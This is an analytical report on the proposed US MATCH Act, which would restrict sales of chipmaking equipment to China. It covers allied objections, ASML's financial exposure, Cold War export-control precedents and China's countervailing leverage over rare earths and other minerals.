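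Washington has also tried to build a coalition through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. Digital Pakistan reports that the Netherlands joined in June 2026, during a visit on which its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, also lobbied against the MATCH Act. Joining does not oblige a country to ban any particular sale, so membership is weak evidence of how a country will act on export controls.

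### What the MATCH Act would do

The bill's two main parts cover certain types of equipment, wherever in China they are going, and particular companies and fabs, whatever they are buying. Three published versions differ in ways that matter to the allies: U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the original House bill; U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026); and U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a rewrite that the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered in committee in April.

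| Provision | Original House bill | Senate bill | House rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners for any Chinese-owned fab | Licence, which officials must refuse | Licence, which officials must refuse | Licence, which officials normally refuse |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, which officials must refuse | Licence, which officials must refuse | Licence |
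| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| When US rules apply to an ally's firms | The ally has not matched them | The ally has not matched them, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security | The ally has not matched them |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

Under the ban, a Chinese fab making 28 nm chips for cars could no longer buy a new immersion scanner. This goes well beyond today's Dutch rules, which let officials judge each sale of an older model. The ban would cover the whole country because a scanner sold to an ordinary fab can end up in an advanced one. It would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs, so Samsung could still equip its plant in Xi'an, but not a new one elsewhere in China.

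The bill also covers other equipment that China cannot make both in high volume and to the market leader's standard. Under the Senate version, China counts as able to do so only if its suppliers can meet 75% of demand from China and the other targeted countries, and chipmakers elsewhere are willing to use the Chinese tool. But immersion scanners are on a fixed list, so ASML could not resume sales just because China had built a good scanner.

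At present, a sister company of a listed chipmaker can often keep buying until officials list it too. Under the original bills, the restrictions would automatically cover any new subsidiary or joint venture of the five named chipmakers, as Tom's Hardware points out. The House rewrite drops Huawei and Hua Hong from the list but still covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, so Hua Hong would be restricted if it began making 7 nm chips under licence from SMIC.

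All three versions also treat Chinese toolmakers as covered facilities. Allies would have to stop sending them most parts that contain a chip or any American content. For Japan, this could mean no longer supplying components for the Chinese immersion scanner. A plain lens contains no chip, so it might fall outside the rule unless the factory that made it relied on American equipment.

The bill's definition of servicing covers remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. The original versions would have barred ASML from doing any of this at a covered fab. The version that congressional negotiators agreed on in December lets companies apply for US permission, which returns the decision to the administration. An administration that wants better relations with Beijing could approve most applications, and a stricter one could refuse them all.

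If an ally does not match the American controls in time, the Commerce Department must apply US rules to the ally's companies. It could remove the ally's exemption from the foreign direct product rule, or forbid the use of American components in machines bound for China. The department could lift these rules once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days if officials found that the ally had materially weakened its controls.

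ChinaTalk considers the House and Senate versions identical in substance and different mainly in tone, but the fallback is an important exception. Under the House versions, US rules take effect automatically if the allies have not matched them. Under the Senate version, officials must first certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine US security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch could put off certifying this and continue negotiating.

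The House versions of the bill would expire after five years. If one became law at the end of 2026, it would lapse at the end of 2031, before the AI Futures Project expects Chinese immersion machines to make 7 nm chips on a large scale. The Commerce Department could keep its rules in place after that, but Congress would no longer require it to.

### Where the bill stands

The bill had moved slowly since April. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute the sudden push for stricter controls to a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Republican chairs of three House committees called on Congress on 12 November to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill.

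On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the MATCH Act in the defence package. Eastland reported the next day that Congress could release the package within days, but still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will very probably become law if it stays in the package.

Reports differ on the deadline in the latest version of the bill. Digi24 gives 150 days, while The Economist, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, gives eight months, which matches the 240 days in the House rewrite. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 28 August.

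A longer deadline gives diplomats more time but also gives Chinese fabs more time to stockpile. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, 240 days would allow

90 × 240 / 365 ≈ 59

more machines, adding about a sixth to the 343 that China has imported. The Dutch government could prevent this by refusing licences in the meantime. Samsung's rush to ship HBM before the 2024 ban shows how fast companies can move when they have a date to beat.

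Two other bills in the same package affect how fair the MATCH Act looks to the allies, though both deal with finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sold abroad.

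### What the allies object to

The Dutch government mainly objects to American law applying in the Netherlands. It told parliament in written answers that each country was responsible for its own export controls. Sjoerdsma said more bluntly that the United States was "not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing in November that the government was trying to stop the bill from passing.

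The EU has backed the Netherlands. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. France's trade minister said the EU would "have a response" if its companies suffered. UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker* reports that France and Ireland were among the countries that supported the Dutch, while a Polish deputy minister urged both sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

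Šefčovič also said that Europe's existing controls had prevented leaks, according to ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026). Preventing leaks does not address the main concern of the bill's supporters, which is legal sales. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, calls this problem the "allied gap" and includes in it ASML's sales to Chinese companies that were already on American restriction lists.

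### How much money is at stake

China's share of ASML's 2025 sales is 27%, 29.1% or 33%, depending on the source. The figures may differ because some include servicing and others count only new machines. The sources all expect the share to fall to about 20% in 2026.

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%, according to IO+. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the midpoint would be

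32.7 × 0.145 ≈ €4.7 billion.

But IO+ reports that estimates of ASML's service revenue in China are usually between $1 billion and $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure must include lost sales of machines, perhaps because customers would not buy a scanner that nobody could maintain. JPMorgan estimates a somewhat smaller loss, 10% of ASML's expected revenue for 2028. Losses of this size would hurt the company but not threaten it, especially while it has more orders from elsewhere than it can quickly fill.

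The bill's sponsors reply that American toolmakers have already had to stop servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs. The complaint is reasonable, but it also gives the allies reason to suspect that the bill serves American companies as well as American security. The House rewrite forbids officials to delay the deadline if that would harm US companies' technological lead over allied companies.

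### The double standard, and which threat comes first

Europeans also ask why ASML should stop selling older scanners to China when Nvidia has been allowed to sell AI chips there. The Trump administration approved such sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds, which made the security concerns look negotiable. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands and Bernd Lange of Germany, argue that such selective enforcement could erode European trust in American leadership on technology.

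The criticism applies more to the White House than to the bill's supporters in Congress, many of whom want to restrict both chips and machines. If the AI Overwatch Act also passes, it will reduce the double standard but not eliminate it, because that bill targets Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200s that the administration has let Nvidia sell to China. Nvidia says it has stopped those sales, but it could reverse that business decision if Washington still allowed them.

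The two sides also rank threats differently. For most European governments, Russia is the nearer military threat, and China is mainly a trade problem and a source of support for Russia's war. Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, calls communist China the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Politico asked whether Ricketts would accept changes to protect European industry and was told he would not.

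Fear of Russia makes European governments less interested in a contest over Chinese chips, but also more dependent on American weapons and intelligence. CSIS warns that allies may fear losing both if they refuse American demands. That fear could lead them to comply in 2027 but, over time, make them more eager to depend less on the United States.

### Pressing the allies or bargaining with them

The case for pressuring the allies is that bargaining with them has been slow. The Dutch began licensing ASML's older immersion scanners almost two years after the United States restricted its own toolmakers. By then Chinese fabs had bought many of the machines they now use to make 7 nm chips. A deadline of 150 or 240 days would have stopped far more of those sales.

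CSIS argues that the bill is based on a mistaken view of what allied governments can do, because the Netherlands and Japan cannot control goods that aren't already on the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries. This seems too strong, since both countries introduced national controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. But changing the rules does take time and political support, and a law that looks like an American order makes that support harder to win. New controls are also unlikely to come through Wassenaar, because the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

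CSIS makes a better point about the US government's capacity to carry out the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many experienced staff, including people who negotiated the earlier agreements, and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments. Under the bill, this smaller agency would have to identify the equipment, negotiate with several countries and write new rules within months.

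Washington could make a deal easier by offering something in return, and the Senate bill describes an agreement with "positive incentives" as the most sustainable approach. Tariff relief is an obvious incentive, but in late November the administration proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU and Japan. The EU was already trying to protect a 2025 agreement that caps American tariffs on its goods at 15%. The United States would give up little by promising to respect that cap, but it would be offering the EU something the EU thinks it already has.

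The administration has told European officials that the bill was Congress's idea and not something it wanted. This could help both sides, because American negotiators can present themselves as more reasonable than Congress. But it works only if the allies believe the administration will enforce the law, and some people in the industry hope Trump will apply it lightly.

I think the threat is powerful but hard to carry out in full.

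ASML makes its EUV light sources in California, so the United States could in theory stop it from building any EUV machines. But TSMC, Intel and Micron need those machines, and cutting ASML off would damage the American AI industry more than ASML's sales of older scanners to China do. Fines and limits on particular components are more credible threats, and they would probably be enough, because ASML would be risking its access to American technology and customers to protect about a fifth of its sales.

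European governments could order their companies not to comply with US rules, but this would probably have little effect. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to obey them. Many large companies left Iran anyway, because they valued the American market more. ASML would face a harder choice, since obeying the United States could also bring penalties under the new Chinese decrees.

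### Whether companies could remove American technology

A toolmaker could try to escape American rules by building machines without American technology. The MATCH Act would make this very difficult because it covers foreign machines with any American content, as well as those containing chips presumably designed or made with American tools. Replacing most of a machine's American parts would not exempt it.

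Some American parts have substitutes. Gigaphoton of Japan makes lasers for DUV scanners, so ASML does not depend entirely on its American subsidiary Cymer for those. Replacing the chips inside the tools is much harder, because nearly every chip factory uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. A European or Japanese toolmaker would need chips from a fab that uses none of these companies' machines, and the most likely place to find one in the next decade is China.

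The satellite industry shows the appeal and the limits of avoiding American parts. After the United States tightened its controls on satellite exports in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it described as free of restricted American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American manufacturers complained that they had lost business because of the rules. But Thales dropped the product in 2013, after an American supplier was found to have wrongly described some of its parts as unrestricted. Washington relaxed the rules for many commercial satellites the following year.

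Chipmaking tools contain far more American technology than those satellites did, so a full escape from US control before the 2030s looks unlikely. A gradual shift away from American parts is more plausible. When a European company has two equally good suppliers for a new part, it now has a reason to avoid the American one, and each such choice would slightly weaken future American threats.

### The Cold War precedent

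The United States and its allies once coordinated their export controls through a standing body called CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO member except Iceland. Members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. Exceptions for the most sensitive goods needed every member's consent, so the United States could veto a French or Japanese sale of those goods.

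American aid and a shared fear of the Soviet Union held CoCom together. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents repeatedly waived the penalty because they did not want to weaken the allies they were trying to protect. A president could treat the MATCH Act similarly if the final text allows enough discretion.

The allies did not always follow the American lead. During the Korean War, CoCom adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade and saw little sense in the difference, since China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra controls in 1957 over American objections, and most other members followed.

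In the best-known leak, between 1982 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The sellers got export approval by describing the machines as simpler models. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the deal to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese government at first found nothing wrong.

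When the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress later restricted imports from the companies responsible, and Japan increased its penalties and hired more export control staff. Norwegian investigators found that companies in several other European countries had made similar sales. It is unclear how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

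In this case, Washington was asking Japan and Norway to enforce a rule that they had already agreed to and their companies had broken. The Dutch have not agreed to stop all immersion sales, so although supporters of the MATCH Act could cite the case as evidence that pressure works, it is weaker evidence that pressure would work on the Dutch.

A closer parallel is the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy opposed him, and their companies went ahead with deliveries. Reagan lifted the ban after five months, in return for a promise to study a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc.

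The United States has more leverage today because only it can supply the light source for ASML's EUV machines, whereas European companies could find other sources for much of the pipeline equipment. But China is one of the largest customers of every major toolmaker, while trade with the Soviet bloc was a small part of Western commerce. The allies also have no CoCom in which to agree on export controls, so each has to negotiate with Washington while wondering whether its competitors will get better terms.

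## What China can withhold in return

China produces most of the world's supply of several materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and in 2025 it used them as leverage to make Washington suspend an export rule. The threat of another cut-off has made the Trump administration slower to add controls, but it did not prevent a new chip rule in November 2026. The United States and its allies can probably replace most of what China withholds sooner than China can replace ASML's machines. Until the United States and its allies do so, a shortage of magnets or cheap chips can disrupt car factories within weeks, while a ban on chipmaking machines takes years to have its full effect.

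### What China controls

The replacement times for gallium and older chips are rough inferences from idle plants and from one company's experience.

| | Main uses in chips and defence | China's share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Chips for telecoms, lasers and military electronics | 99% of primary production | Probably a few years |
| Germanium | Fibre optics, infrared lenses, satellite solar cells | Largest producer; 23% of US imports in 2021–24 | Partly replaceable now |
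| Rare earths and magnets | Thin films and polishing in fabs; motors, jet engines, lasers | 69% of mining, 91% of refining, 94% of magnets | Early 2030s; longer for heavy rare earths |
| Older chips | Cars and consumer electronics | About two-thirds of 28 nm chips | More than a year, even for one supplier |

Gallium is used in chips made of gallium arsenide or gallium nitride instead of silicon. These chips have no good substitute in many military uses. AI processors use silicon, so a gallium shortage would hurt arms makers more than Nvidia.

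Gallium is used in such small quantities that China's dominant share may be easier to replace than it looks. *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey report (Schnebele, 2026), puts American consumption at 19 tonnes in 2025 and estimates that countries other than China, Japan and Russia have idle plants that could make about 100 tonnes a year. Other importers would also want this output, and several of the plants closed about a decade ago, but restarting them should still be far easier than building an EUV machine.

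Germanium buyers already have alternatives to China. Belgium, Canada and Germany process it, and a mine in Alaska produces ore that contains it, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025 (Johnston, *Rare Earths*, 2026), and its shares of refining and magnet production are higher than its share of mining (Freedom Bunker, *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation*, 2026). Fabs use rare earths to deposit thin films and polish wafers. Electric motors in the F-35 fighter need dysprosium to withstand heat, and jet engines need yttrium (Chatham House, *China’s rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington’s military primacy*, 2025).

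New mines alone will not end this dependence. American output of rare-earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025, but motor makers need finished magnets. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* points out that China dominates magnet production too. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, expects new plants in Australia, Canada, Norway and Japan to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s if they reach their planned capacity. Reducing it will take longer for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, because they are harder to separate and their markets are small.

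The figure for 28 nm chips comes from The Economist, in the article carried by Hindustan Times. It probably overstates China's leverage, because many of these chips go into products that Chinese factories assemble and export. The magazine also warns that barring China from buying DUV machines would stop it from expanding this production. Tighter American controls could therefore cause a milder version of the shortage that China can threaten to create.

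### The first bans and the rare-earth rules

China did not retaliate directly against the American controls of October 2022. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the controls surprised Beijing, which needed time to work out what tools it had.

In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium to any country. In December 2024, after the largest American package of controls on chipmaking machines, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

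The two bans had very different effects. American imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in 2025, to 7 tonnes, and the average price in Europe doubled. Gallium imports more than doubled, to 25 tonnes, although the ban was in force until November. Other countries together make only about 9 tonnes of primary gallium a year, so much of this metal was probably Chinese and evaded the ban by passing through third countries.

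Countries outside the dispute also lost supplies. China's total reported exports of germanium metal fell 80%, from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025.

The rare-earth rules did more damage. In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and yttrium. According to McGuire, American carmakers warned that they would soon have to shut down for lack of magnets. In July, *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had told the Bureau of Industry and Security to avoid tough moves on China.

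The bureau nevertheless issued its affiliates rule on 29 September, which would have reached nearly 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin Global (2025). Ten days later, China announced controls that copied much of American export law. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) describes rules for listed foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the value. A listed $50,000 component would meet that threshold with $50 of Chinese rare earths, while the usual American threshold of 25% would require $12,500 of American parts.

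China also adopted its own 50% ownership rule. A separate provision required licences for rare earths used to develop or make logic chips at 14 nm or below, or memory with at least 256 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s new rare-earth curbs target chipmaking industry in retaliation to US restrictions*. These rules could have slowed supplies to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Nobody knows by how much, because the two governments agreed a truce before the rules on foreign-made products took effect.

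### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the Entity List since December 2024. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials warned the Dutch government of further restrictions unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive. On 30 September 2025, the day after the affiliates rule came out, the Dutch government took control of the company's major decisions. A Dutch court also stripped Wingtech of its control.

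On 4 October China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips. Nissan cut production at two factories, and Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz raised concerns about their supplies. China eased the ban in early November. The Dutch government then suspended its order as a gesture of goodwill, but the court's orders stayed in place.

A year later the company has in effect split. The officials the court appointed to oversee Nexperia say Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct the rest of the business and set fines of up to €300 million for violations. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal force in China. Nexperia is also suing Wingtech and others for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

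Replacing Chinese production has been slow, even though the technology is old. Nexperia's Chinese branch complained in late 2025 about a $300 million expansion in Malaysia and an internal goal of moving 90% of sourcing out of China by mid-2026, according to Jacobs in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. In November 2026 Nexperia was still adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Malaysian expansion costs less than one high-NA EUV machine, but carmakers had no reason to pay for a second source until the first one stopped delivering.

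### The truce and what 2026 changed

Trump and Xi agreed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and in exchange China suspended its October rules, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Johnston reports that the April rare-earth controls stayed in force, with general licences for selected exporters, although the White House said the deal had in effect removed them.

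The 2026 summits mostly put off settling the dispute. After the May meeting in Beijing, the White House said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, but Beijing's statements did not mention this (S&P Global, 2026). The September summit in Washington extended the truce by two months but made no progress on rare earths or chip controls (Cyprus Mail, *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road*, 2026). In November, both governments extended their suspensions to match the longer truce. The leaders met again in Shenzhen that month but announced no breakthrough.

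| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 rare-earth licences | In force |
| China's ban on exports of these minerals to the US military | In force |

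### Whether the threat deters new controls

The affiliates rule is the clearest case of deterrence, because Washington gave up a rule it had just issued in exchange for China suspending its own. There are also signs of wider caution. By February 2026 the administration had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in US data centres, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. But those measures concerned Chinese companies' business in America and would not have slowed Chinese chipmaking. Trump also wanted trade deals and friendly summits, so he might have held back even without a Chinese threat.

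A better test came in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington would add no new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting minerals. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad anyway. The restriction was serious, since the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

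Beijing threatened countermeasures. Its suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire 11 days after the American rule came out, so it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Instead it extended the suspension by two months, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, had advised Beijing to hold off on rare-earth controls and try to persuade the friendlier members of Trump's team, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (2026). China has reasons to fear the end of the truce, including higher tariffs and more export controls.

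The threat therefore seems to work best on an administration that wants a deal, and less well once a scandal has made restraint politically damaging. It has even less influence on Congress, which has advanced the MATCH Act despite it. If the bill becomes law at the end of December, the truce will expire less than two weeks later, and China could respond by letting its suspensions lapse. It could also pressure the allies during the months they have to match American rules. Japan is already subject to Chinese rare-earth restrictions, and BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* (2026) says it is unclear whether Beijing will relax them.

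### Comparing the two sides

Camba argues that American chokepoints will outlast Chinese ones. Rare-earth bans raise prices, which pays for new mines and refineries elsewhere, while each new generation of chips leaves China with more to copy. Estimated timelines support this argument. New rare-earth plants could be running by the early 2030s, but the AI Futures Project's midpoint estimate for Chinese-made immersion scanners that can produce 7 nm chips is about 2035, and its estimate for EUV scanners is later still.

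One of Camba's examples also shows how efforts to replace Chinese supplies can stall. After a dispute between China and Japan in 2010, rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold and Japan found new suppliers. Fifteen years later China still dominated refining, because cheap Chinese supplies had returned and few investors wanted to compete with them. The USCC, which advises Congress, warns in *Chained to China* (2025) that China's leverage will keep growing if other countries do not act. Trump's claim that the United States will have everything it needs within ten months looks far too optimistic.

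Cost favours China. In 2025 the United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal, $66 million of germanium and $165 million of rare-earth compounds and metals. Even if all of it had come from China, the lost sales would be

15 + 66 + 165 = $246 million,

against the $19 billion that the three largest American toolmakers earned in China that year. Finished magnets would add to China's losses, but the gap is enormous. Camba replies that bans also hurt Chinese manufacturers, because traders hoard material and prices rise at home. An export ban should normally leave more for domestic buyers, so this effect would probably fade.

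| What a government withholds | Cost to the side withholding it | Harm to third countries |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Low, since China has never received any | Low |
| Immersion scanners and servicing | High, mainly for ASML | Lost Dutch sales; tighter supply of older chips |
| Gallium and germanium | Very low | Higher prices and smaller supplies |
| Rare earths and magnets | Low | High, especially for carmakers |
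| Older chips | High, for Chinese chipmakers and exporters | High |

Third countries suffer from both sides' controls. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to China after the American rule of November 2026. Bans on common inputs usually disrupt more businesses than bans on specialised machines, because many more factories use those inputs. This risk of disruption gives Europe and Japan a reason to build alternatives to Chinese supplies and to resist American controls that might provoke another cut-off.

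McGuire thinks the United States can escalate further than China. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire pointed out that large Chinese technology companies still depend on TSMC's chips, which Washington could cut off at once. Many cars from the Chinese carmaker BYD use 4 nm chips for driver assistance. When American carmakers ran short of magnets, Washington could have blocked chip sales to BYD and then lifted the ban in return for magnets. It could also cut Chinese banks off from the dollar.

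The opposing view is that such power matters little if presidents will not use it. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Reuters that China's rare-earth leverage "ties the president's hands". McGuire partly agrees. In an interview the week the affiliates rule came out, he said that American reluctance had reversed the advantage. Within weeks, Washington faced the kind of confrontation he had described and suspended the rule.

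Nobody has tried McGuire's measures, so that choice does not show that they would fail. But they would take customers from TSMC, could disrupt trade far beyond China, and would push Chinese phone and car companies towards SMIC. A president might accept those consequences in a severe crisis, but Beijing has good reason to doubt that one would do so over a shortage of magnets.
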